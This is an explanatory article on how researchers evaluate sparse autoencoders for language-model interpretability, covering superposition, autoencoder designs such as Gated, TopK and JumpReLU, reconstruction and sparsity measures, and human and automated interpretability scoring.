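# How the standards for judging sparse autoencoders changed

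## What a sparse autoencoder does and why it is hard to grade

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a combination of a few parts from a very large set. Researchers hope that each part stands for one thing a person could name, such as French text, a legal citation or an apostrophe. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the insides of trained networks to work out how they compute. It is unsupervised, meaning that nobody specifies in advance which concepts the autoencoder should find.

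Interest grew quickly after autumn 2023, when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, reported results on small language models. By June 2024, a team at OpenAI had trained an autoencoder with 16 million parts on the internal states of GPT-4 (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). From the start, it was unclear how to tell a good autoencoder from a bad one. Researchers first judged autoencoders by how faithfully they copied the model's internal state and whether their parts looked meaningful. By 2026, they were also asking whether autoencoders beat simpler tools and random controls.

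### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. The list has 512 entries in one of the two models that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied, and 1,024 in the other. Their vectors came from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output and from which later layers read. One can picture a vector with 512 entries as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions, and much of what follows concerns the directions of these arrows.

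Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron (one unit of a layer, and so one entry in that layer's list), silence or stimulate it, and watch the response. But a single neuron rarely means one thing. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active tells a reader very little. Researchers call neurons like this polysemantic.

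The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) took up the idea that a network represents each feature, roughly a property of the input, as a direction in activation space, and that it packs in more features than the space has dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but if the directions may be slightly off perpendicular, the number that fits grows exponentially with n. This causes interference: when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active too. A network can tolerate the interference if its features are sparse, as a feature for Martin Luther King would be because most tokens do not refer to him, so that two overlapping features seldom occur together.

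To show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five invented features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing the extra features depended on a final nonlinear step, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so filters out weak interference. A purely linear version never stored more features than it had dimensions.

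Superposition remains a hypothesis for real language models, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a single neuron is either on or off, and each of four mutually exclusive contexts calls for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one context and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron although nothing is in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that neurons also become mixtures when a set of perpendicular feature directions is rotated away from the neuron axes. It therefore defines superposition by the directions themselves, which must overlap while a single decoder can still read each feature back to within a stated tolerance.

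On either account, the neuron is a poor unit of analysis, and directions look more promising. If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, we can try to learn the list from many example vectors. Mathematicians and neuroscientists studied this problem as sparse dictionary learning long before language models, and the sparse autoencoder is a way of approaching it that takes little compute.

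### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer, and each unit of that layer is a latent. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a list h of latent activations, most of them zero. A decoder then turns h back into an approximate copy of x, written x̂. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

```
h    = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
x̂    = W_D h + b_D
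loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁
```

Each row of the matrix W_E is a pattern that the encoder compares with x to produce a score. The bias b_E shifts the scores, so a negative bias works as a threshold, and the ReLU sets any score below the threshold to zero. Each column of W_D is one latent's direction. The copy x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant b_D.

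The loss has two parts. The squared error adds up the squared differences between x and its copy. The sparsity penalty adds up the latent activations and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ pushes more latents to zero but makes the copy worse, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. Trainers also hold each decoder column to length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the copy, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

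A sparse autoencoder's dictionary width is the number of latents it has. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser autoencoder.

Suppose a model with three-dimensional activations represents "French text" along (0, 1, 0) and "a date" along (−0.8, 0, −0.6). A token in a date in a French article has the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, so its activation vector is x = (−0.8, 2, −0.6). The autoencoder has six latents. For simplicity, its encoder rows equal its decoder directions (Cunningham and colleagues also tied the two), every encoder bias is −0.1, the decoder bias is zero and λ is 0.2.

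| Latent | Direction | Score for x | Activation after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 ("French text") | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 ("legal text") | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −0.72 | 0 |
| 6 ("a date") | (−0.8, 0, −0.6) | 1 | 0.9 |

The copy is 1.9 times direction 2 plus 0.9 times direction 6, or (−0.72, 1.9, −0.54). The squared error is 0.02, the penalty is 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56, and the loss is 0.58. Only the two correct latents are active.

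Both activations come out 0.1 too small. The exact values, 2 and 1, would copy x perfectly, but their loss would be 0.60, which is higher than the loss for the shrunken values. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage among the faults of the penalty, which only approximates L0. They replaced it with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

A second token carries only "legal text", at strength 2, so its activation vector is (−1.2, −1.6, 0). Latent 4 correctly fires at 1.9, but latents 5 and 6 also fire, at 0.86 each, because their directions overlap with direction 4. The autoencoder therefore detects a date that is not there, and the squared error rises to about 2.03. L0 averages 2.5 over the two tokens. A bias of −1 on latent 6 would prevent the false detection, but it would also erase the real date on the first token. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions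 have far more room for nearly perpendicular directions, which reduces the overlap, but a real model may also hold vastly more features.

### Nobody has the list of true features

In the example, we can check the learned features against the true ones because we invented the true ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case using two separate sets of vectors, the model's true feature directions and the learned decoder directions. Training has no access to the true directions. The working assumption is that an autoencoder that copies its input well using few latents will learn directions close to the true ones.

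The premise can fail even in three dimensions. If the autoencoder has a latent that points along the first token's activation, roughly (−0.36, 0.89, −0.27), that latent alone reconstructs the activation almost exactly. Its loss on this token is about 0.44, so a single latent for "a date in a French article" scores better than the two features that actually produced the activation, which have a loss of 0.58. Limited width discourages this, because a latent used for one mixture is unavailable for anything else. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both describe the extreme case without that limit, an infinitely wide autoencoder with an L0 of 1. It can copy every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but it reveals nothing about the model.

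Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, called the ground truth, that could be used to catch such errors. What the list should contain is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They preferred the third definition, admitted that it is slightly circular, and advised against committing to a definition too early. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are composed of features in any fundamental sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. If features are only a convenient description, the list does not exist, and the best autoencoder is the most useful one.

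Much of the literature uses "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the autoencoder learned, which makes it easier to overlook that the two may not match. Calling the learned unit a "latent" keeps them separate and makes clear that "this latent captures that feature" is a claim that needs evidence.

Most of machine learning judges a model by its loss on held-out data. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent measure for their autoencoder and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate measured the total information in the autoencoder and the data together, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and runs with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than much sparser ones. They instead combined manual inspection, statistics on how often latents fired, reconstruction error and experiments on toy models whose features they knew.

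These measures are proxy metrics, stand-ins for a quality that nobody can measure directly. Toy models come closest to a direct test, because researchers can compare the latents with the features they planted. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a large artificial test set, plants 16,384 known features in a 768-dimensional space and scores each latent as a yes-or-no detector of the feature it matches best. The usefulness of such a test depends on how accurately its builders guessed what real activations look like.

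### Tools for testing latents

On real models, researchers often rely on concepts they can label themselves. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples. Given activations from French and non-French text, it learns a weighted sum of their entries that separates the two, without needing an autoencoder. A k-sparse probe may use only k of the available units. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used such probes to find individual neurons, and later researchers applied them to latents. If a probe restricted to one latent detects French well, the autoencoder has probably isolated something close to French.

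Probes and single latents both produce a score, and turning that score into a yes or no requires a cutoff. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures performance without choosing one. The ROC curve plots the share of positive examples correctly flagged against the share of negative examples wrongly flagged as the cutoff varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

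Steering tests the other direction, from latent to behaviour, by altering a model's activations while it runs to change its output. In an early version, Bricken and colleagues fixed a latent for Arabic script at its highest observed value and sampled text from the model to check that the output changed in line with their interpretation of the latent. A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses, and steering can show whether changing that information affects the output.

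A standard of success for sparse autoencoders combines a quantity, a comparison, and a claim that the quantity supports. If a new design has a lower squared error than an older one at the same width and L0, it reconstructs activations more accurately for that width and L0. Concluding that it has also found more of the model's features requires the premise that failed in the French example. Changing the comparison changes the claim too. A latent that detects harmful requests with an AUC of 0.9 beats guessing, which shows that the autoencoder has kept the relevant information, but only a comparison with a linear probe shows whether anyone should use the latent for the job. The quantity itself may be faulty. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, asks that a proxy metric follow the ground truth where one exists, rise as training proceeds, give the same score when rerun,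 separate autoencoders by more than its own noise, and rank them the same way under interchangeable settings. Shi and colleagues grade claims by strength, from the presence of a feature in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation, and put a successful probe near the bottom of that scale. A claim near the top needs an intervention on the feature and a measured change in what the model does.

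## Reconstruction error and sparsity as the first measures of progress

Through 2024, the usual argument for a new kind of sparse autoencoder was that it copied activations more accurately than earlier kinds without using more latents per input. L0, the number of latents active on an input, is a simple count. Copying error is less straightforward because researchers measure it both by the distance between the copy and the original and by how much worse the language model's predictions become when the copy replaces the original.

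### Measuring the error

Squared error on its own means little. The size of activation vectors can differ by orders of magnitude between places in a model, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) note in *Gemma Scope*, a report from Google DeepMind. Researchers therefore divide the error by that of a trivial stand-in, which outputs the average activation for every token. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and subtracting it from one gives the explained variance:

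```
FVU                = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²
explained variance = 1 − FVU
```

Here x̄ is the average activation vector. If an autoencoder's squared error averages 0.2 and the stand-in's averages 1.0, the explained variance is 80%.

FVU counts every error by its size, but the model may depend heavily on some parts of an activation vector and not at all on others. The second kind of measure takes this into account. Researchers run the language model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with the autoencoder's copy, and run the later layers on that copy. They call this splicing. Then they measure the model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The increase over the model's normal loss is the delta LM loss.

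Bricken and colleagues reported a normalised version, loss recovered, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write out in full:

```
loss recovered = 1 − (L_spliced − L_normal) / (L_zeroed − L_normal)
```

L_zeroed is the model's loss when researchers replace the activation with zeros. An autoencoder that reconstructs the activation perfectly scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

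Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0, its loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation is 2.4, and its loss when the activation is zeroed is 10.0. The autoencoder recovers 1 − 0.4/8.0, or 95%, of the loss. If a milder reference, such as the average activation, gives a loss of 5.0, the same autoencoder recovers 1 − 0.4/3.0, or 87%. In both cases it raises the loss by 0.4, which cuts the typical probability of the correct next token from about 14% to 9%.

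In real models the reference matters far more than this. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the later conference version of the Gated paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, lists the losses for Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. The model's normal loss is 2.54. Zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 raises it to 30.36, but zeroing the output of the MLP (the layer's block of neurons) raises it only to 2.59. An autoencoder that added 0.02 to the loss would therefore score 99.9% on the residual stream and 56% on the MLP output. At one site in layer 27, some autoencoders scored above 100%. The text used to train the autoencoders differed from Gemma's own training text, and replacing the activations at that site with their average lowered the model's loss.

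Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought that setting activations to zero was too poor a baseline, and that replacing them with their average was easier to justify. They also pointed out that the choice of baseline cannot change which of two autoencoders scores higher at the same site, because it only rescales the score. It does change the score itself, so "95% recovered" may sound close to a complete account of a layer without being one.

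### The frontier and the designs that moved it

Any autoencoder can lower its error by activating more latents per input, so a single pair of error and L0 values is weak evidence that one design is better than another. Researchers instead train a series of autoencoders of each design at one width, varying the strength of the sparsity penalty, and plot error against L0. The lowest errors reached at each L0 form the reconstruction–sparsity frontier. If one design has lower error than another at every L0, researchers call it a Pareto improvement.

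Reconstruction error and sparsity became the standard test because they need no labelled data or human judgement, and a computer can measure them on every autoencoder in a large batch. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the JumpReLU design, computed its error measures on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. For its human ratings, five people made 405 judgements, covering five latents from each of 81 autoencoders. Two teams could also compare curves across papers if they used the same model, layer, width and definition of error.

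The 2024 designs all addressed a weakness of the ReLU encoder that appears in the previous section's worked example. The latent for "a date" scores 0.96 on the "legal text" token and 1 on the token with a real date, so a bias that removes the false detection also nearly removes the real one. The encoder has to determine both whether a latent is active and how strongly, and one bias cannot do both well.

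In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced Gated sparse autoencoders, which split the encoder into a gate that decides whether each latent is on and a separate part that estimates its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the activations. On Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model, Gated autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones at equal L0, and at many sites they needed half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. Training them takes up to 50% more computation, so the team gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair.

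The TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues (June 2024) keeps only the k largest latents on each token. At a width of 32,768, it had a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and sparsity than ReLU and was roughly level with Gated. Its lead over ReLU grew with width. TopK also lets researchers set L0 directly instead of searching for the penalty that produces it. The team acknowledged that using exactly k latents for every token, however simple or complicated, is a drawback.

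**JumpReLU** (July 2024) gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting scores below it to zero and leaving scores above it unchanged. Its penalty is based on L0 itself, the number of active latents. That count changes in jumps, which normally leaves training with no slope to follow, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated the slope of the average loss from the scores close to each threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents and equal L0, JumpReLU reconstructed consistently better than Gated and as well as or slightly better than TopK. The team called it "a mild improvement".

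In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2024), Bussmann, Leask and Nanda applied TopK's limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens. The encoder keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. At an average of 32 active latents, reconstruction error was lower than TopK's on both GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI model) and Gemma 2 2B.

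The table applies these encoders to the two tokens from the earlier example, with settings chosen by hand. Gated has no row because, in the form its inventors used, it is mathematically equivalent to an encoder with JumpReLU thresholds.

| Encoder | Latents active on "a date in a French article" | Latents active on "legal text" | L0 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias −0.1 | 2, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 2.5 | 1.03 |
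| TopK, k = 2 | 2, 6 | 4, and either 5 or 6 | 2 | 0.46 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.98 | 2, 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| BatchTopK, average k = 1.5 | 2, 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

Error and L0 both fall from the top of the table to the bottom, even though all four encoders use the same six directions. The whole gain comes from encoding activations more accurately with those directions. A better tradeoff between error and sparsity therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found better concepts.

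Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the decoder directions of real autoencoders by replacing the trained encoders with a slower, more powerful search algorithm that picked latents from those directions. The Gated directions kept a small advantage at most sparsity levels, but the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ordinary one. The best ordinary dictionary came from an autoencoder trained at an L0 of about 99, compared with about 20 for the Gated one. In a second experiment, on the one-layer model, they froze an ordinary autoencoder's directions and corrected only the strengths of its activations, which closed a small part of the gap with the Gated autoencoder. They concluded that Gated training improves the encoder and decoder directions as well as the strengths. In the search test, though, there looks to be only a modest improvement in the decoder directions,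 which people read as the model's concepts.

Reported gains also depended on how carefully researchers matched L0. A penalty coefficient controls L0 only indirectly, and Bussmann and colleagues complained that the JumpReLU paper had picked whichever autoencoders came closest to the target, and so compared autoencoders with quite different L0. In their own tests on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels, but it beat JumpReLU on the increase in the language model's loss only at k = 16. The two measures of error thus favoured different designs, and the frontier doesn't show which measure to trust. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret BatchTopK's latents, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are alike. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses BatchTopK for every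 autoencoder it trains.

### Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in August 2024, applied the JumpReLU design on a large scale. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Training them took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. DeepMind aimed to give researchers outside large companies autoencoders that they could not afford to train themselves.

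Lieberum and colleagues used delta LM loss as their main measure of error and FVU as the secondary one, and plotted each against L0. FVU was roughly the same for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but delta LM loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. Their explanation is that every later layer reads from the residual stream, while a single MLP or attention block contributes only a small part of it, so a large error in one block's output is a small error in the residual stream.

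The two measures also gave different impressions of how well an autoencoder works on a model it wasn't trained on. The team took autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and spliced them into the version tuned to follow instructions. The loss rose only slightly more than it did with autoencoders trained on the tuned model, but the FVU results were less encouraging. The team guessed that tuning adds some features for conversation that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, an autoencoder can have a low delta LM loss and still lack the features that someone studying a chat assistant would want. Scores also varied with the text. They were best on a set of mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, probably because the autoencoders were trained on mostly English data.

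Wider autoencoders reconstructed better at equal L0, but Lieberum and colleagues were hesitant to conclude that the widest one available should be used. Latents in a narrow autoencoder often split into several more specialised latents in a wider one, so some of the extra width goes to finer versions of concepts the narrow one already represented. Some may also go to frequent combinations, like the single latent for "a date in a French article" in the earlier example. Lieberum and colleagues said it was unclear whether this helps or hurts practical uses, and that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of quality.

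### Where the frontier breaks down

Gao and colleagues had given a more basic reason for caution two months earlier. They considered it unfair to compare squared error between autoencoders of different widths, because a wider autoencoder passes more information through the same number of active latents. It could have a lower error for that reason alone. For example, choosing 32 latents out of 32,768 can convey about 362 bits, before counting how strongly each latent fires, while choosing 32 out of 16.8 million can convey about 650 bits.

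If we keep widening the autoencoder, the frontier becomes meaningless. In the extreme case from the previous section, an autoencoder with a latent for every activation reaches zero error at an L0 of 1. No design could beat that point, yet Gao and colleagues call such an autoencoder "completely structure-less and uninteresting", and they concluded that improving the frontier "is not always strictly better". Real autoencoders are much narrower than this, so the argument does not show that any particular gain of 2024 was meaningless, but it does show that a lower curve should not be the goal.

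The frontier also stops being informative when L0 is high. GPT-2 small has 768-dimensional activations, and once several hundred latents can be active, an autoencoder can reconstruct them well by learning the few hundred directions of greatest variation and using those on nearly every token. Gao and colleagues saw signs of this at an L0 of 256 and clear evidence at 512, where many latents fired very often and were noticeably harder to interpret.

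The team expected error to approach zero as width grew, as it does with unlimited width, but their curves fitted the data substantially better with a constant term that added width did not remove. They do not fully understand why, but they suspect that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, including some plain noise. When they trained on 768-dimensional random noise, error fell very slowly, roughly as width to the power −0.04, against −0.26 for real GPT-2 activations. If they are right, some of the remaining error contains nothing worth explaining, and a design that reduces it would improve the frontier without capturing any more concepts.

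### OpenAI's four other measures

Gao and colleagues proposed four measures besides squared error, because sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that are useful for purposes such as understanding how the model works.

The first was **downstream loss**, the splicing test. They criticised loss recovered for the same reason as the Gated team. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scored 98.2% on the zeroing scale. Yet they found that a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining computation would predict text as well as GPT-4 does with the autoencoder spliced in. Language models improve slowly as computation grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in training computation. Anyone who studied GPT-4 through this autoencoder alone would be studying a considerably weaker model. Converting loss into training computation requires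 a series of language models trained with different amounts of computation, and it does not identify which abilities the splice removed.

**Probe loss** tests whether the autoencoder has found concepts that the researchers expect to be there. The team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment, language and a person's occupation. For each task they fitted a probe to every latent separately and recorded the best result:

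```
probe loss = lowest value, over all latents i and all w and b, of
             the average of −[ y log σ(w z_i + b) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w z_i + b)) ]
```

Here z_i is latent i's score before the activation function, y is the correct answer (1 or 0), and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A low value means at least one latent lines up closely with the concept. TopK generally beat ReLU on this measure, and both did much better than individual entries of the residual stream. For the GPT-4 autoencoders, probe loss also fell during training, even though training used no labels. This is some evidence that concepts improve as squared error falls, at least within one training run. Gao and colleagues warned that the measure was noisy and relied on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

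The third measure, **explainability**, is whether a simple description covers all the places where a latent fires and no others. Recall is the share of a latent's activations that the description predicts, and precision is the share of its predictions that are correct. The team thought that an existing automated score leaned too heavily on recall. In their example, a latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "fires on stop" gets a high score even though it is far too broad. Checking precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so they adapted a cheaper method called Neuron to Graph. It takes passages on which a latent fires, trims each one to the shortest ending that still triggers the latent, and tests which tokens in that ending can be replaced. This produces a list of short token patterns. The patterns had more than 1.5 times as much recall for TopK latents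 as for ReLU latents, with slightly lower precision. The method only captures simple patterns, so a latent for an abstract idea would be scored as inexplicable.

Another test combined explanation with splicing. It replaced each latent's real activation with the value predicted from the latent's patterns, decoded the result, and measured the language model's loss. On GPT-2 small, this preserved more of the model's performance than an explanation based on pairs of adjacent tokens. An autoencoder does poorly on this test if it reconstructs activations well but through latents nobody can describe, or if its latents are clear but miss most of what the model does.

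**Ablation sparsity** concerns a latent's effects. If a model's computation is itself made of sparse pieces, then removing one real feature should change only a few of its predictions. The team removed the active latents one at a time and recorded the change in the score of every possible next token, at that position and later ones, over 16 positions in all. They summarised the list of changes v, which has N entries, as:

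```
effective share of predictions affected = (sum of |v|)² / (N × sum of v²)
```

The measure of how sparse a unit's effects are equals 1/N if only one of N entries changes and 1 if all change equally. For GPT-2 small, it was 10% to 14% for latents, 60% for entries of the residual stream and about 64% for random numbers. By this measure, latents were much more selective than the raw entries. The team assumed that real features should have sparse effects, and presented this as a hypothesis.

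Wider autoencoders generally did better on all four of Gao and colleagues' measures. As L0, the number of active latents per token, increased, the token-pattern explanations got worse, but probe loss and ablation sparsity improved until L0 came close to the size of the activation vector. On a frontier plot of reconstruction error against L0, using fewer latents for the same error always counts as an improvement. The probe loss and ablation sparsity results suggest that an autoencoder can also be too sparse, so the right L0 depends on which property a researcher cares about.

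Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that it was still an open problem to work out which measures best track practical usefulness. They also examined latents directly and found that a large share of randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single concept. Reconstruction error and L0 would not have revealed this. A month later, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote in the JumpReLU paper that the science of evaluating sparse autoencoders was still in its infancy.

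## Human and machine ratings of interpretability

Reconstruction error and L0 do not measure whether a person can tell what a latent represents. The direct way to check is to show people text on which the latent fires and ask what it represents. This is slow, and an autoencoder may have a million latents, so researchers soon used language models for most of this work.

### Human raters

Bricken and colleagues split their 512-neuron layer into more than 4,000 latents and argued, partly from reading through them, that latents are better units of analysis than neurons. The Gated paper made a finer comparison, between the latents of two kinds of autoencoder.

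Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven people rate 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters saw the latents in random order and did not know which autoencoder, layer or site each one came from. The exception was Gemma's attention latents, which they knowingly rated separately because of a debugging problem. For each latent, the rater decided whether any explanation fitted its behaviour, especially on the text where it fired most strongly. The rater then wrote that explanation down and rated whether the latent was interpretable as "Yes", "Maybe" or "No".

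The team counted these answers as 2, 1 and 0. It paired each Gated latent with an ordinary one from the same model, layer and site that the same person had rated, giving 171 pairs. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The p-value was 0.060, so a gap this large would turn up about 6% of the time if Gated latents were no easier to interpret. The results for each model alone were unclear. The team concluded that Gated latents are at least comparable to ordinary ones.

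The Gated design's large gain on the frontier was therefore barely visible to people reading the latents, though a larger study might have found a clearer difference. The JumpReLU team's human ratings also cover a small sample. Five latents per autoencoder can support a comparison between designs, but they are too few out of 131,000 to show more than very little about any single autoencoder.

The question "Is this interpretable?" has no right answer, and a generous rater will say yes more often than a strict one. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used a task with a correct answer. The rater sees five short passages and has to pick out the intruder. The latent fires in four of them, while the intruder activates other latents but not this one. Guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time.

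Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They averaged 65%, and 78% when the passages came from the strongest part of a latent's activation range. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. On a set of 40 latents, two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Paulo and Belrose could not see the passages' activation strength, but they were testing their own method on one small model, so the 65% is not an estimate for sparse autoencoders in general.

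### Scoring by language model

The automated procedure began with neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 and to score the descriptions. OpenAI's announcement of the work called the descriptions imperfect and released them, with their scores, for every neuron in GPT-2. For a latent, the steps are:

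1. Run the language model over a large body of text and record where the latent fires and how strongly.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, some passages on which the latent fires, and ask for a short description of what they share.
3. Give the description to a second model, the judge, with new passages but no activations, and ask it to predict how the latent behaves on them.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

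The automated interpretability score is the degree of agreement in step 4. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues applied automated scoring to latents and reported that they were easier to interpret than directions found by other methods. Bricken and colleagues scored all their latents this way the same year.

Later versions changed what the judge predicts. In the original method, simulation, the judge estimates the activation at each token. This takes a lot of computation and only works well with large models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues therefore introduced two tests in 2024 that take less computation, detection and fuzzing, which need only yes-or-no answers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in a research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used an intermediate method in which the judge estimates the activation level of the strongest token in each passage. The score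 is the rank correlation between the estimated and true levels.

Suppose a latent for dates fires on the passage "They married on 3 May in Lyon", at strength 4 on "3" and 9 on "May".

| Method | What the judge predicts | Correct answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The strength at each token | 4 on "3", 9 on "May", 0 elsewhere |
| Detection | Whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage | Yes |
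| Fuzzing | Whether the latent fires on a highlighted token, say "Lyon" | No |
| Smith and colleagues | The level of the strongest token | The level that contains 9 |

A judge that thought the latent stood for weddings would pass the detection test on this passage, fail fuzzing if the highlighted token were "married", and do badly on simulation. The yes-or-no tests also ignore how strongly a latent fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, built 80 artificial latents and gave each a correct description and a false one. The false one was right about where the latent fires but swapped the contexts of strong and medium activation. A test in which the judge predicts binned activation strengths favoured the correct description for 67 latents, while the yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. Zhang and Wang's own method, in which the judge ranks a weak, a medium and a strong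 example, favoured the correct description for all 80, but it was designed to catch exactly this error.

The choice of test passages matters as much as the question. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. On such a sample, the description "Socrates" gets a perfect score because the judge correctly predicts that the latent never fires. To avoid this, researchers include passages on which the latent fires, and the score then depends on how they choose those passages and which others they include.

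Human judgement is a partial check on the scores. Across Paulo and Belrose's 56 latents, human accuracy at finding intruders had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores but only 0.50 with detection scores. Some of that gap comes from the difference between the tasks, and 56 latents is a small sample. Still, ranking latents by detection score would give a quite different order from a person's ranking.

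The scores also differ little between autoencoder designs. Smith and colleagues trained Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders with 131,000 latents each on Gemma 2 9B and averaged the scores of each one's latents. The averages showed no clear pattern. At some sparsity levels, Gated and TopK scored slightly higher and the JumpReLU variants slightly lower, the reverse of what the frontier would suggest. Zhang and Wang found wider gaps with their ranking method. Averaged over their four groups of latents, accuracy ranged from about 58% for JumpReLU to about 69% for a ReLU variant called PAnneal. But they did not hold L0 equal across designs, and they suspect that their JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders had a high L0, so their results don't establish which design has the clearest latents.

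### Scoring without a written description

A latent may get a low automated score because it has no clear pattern or because the explainer described a clear pattern badly. Paulo and Belrose also object to the assumption that an interpretable latent must have a meaning that fits in a sentence. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can grasp the pattern and tell the passages that activate the latent from those that don't.

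The intruder task does not require a description of the latent, and a language model can do it too. Paulo and Belrose gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50 intruder questions for each of the 56 latents, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. People mostly scored the latents higher than Claude did, which suggests that Claude was not relying on convoluted patterns that people cannot see. The model has to be capable, however, as Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders.

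The same task can test whether a latent means one thing at every strength. Paulo and Belrose took all five passages from text that activates the latent, but drew the intruder from a different tenth of its activation range. If a latent only marked whether a concept was present, the judge would have to guess and would be right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among four of the strongest passages 51% of the time, so most of these latents are not simple on-off markers for single concepts. Descriptions written mainly from the strongest examples are therefore less trustworthy for the weaker ones.

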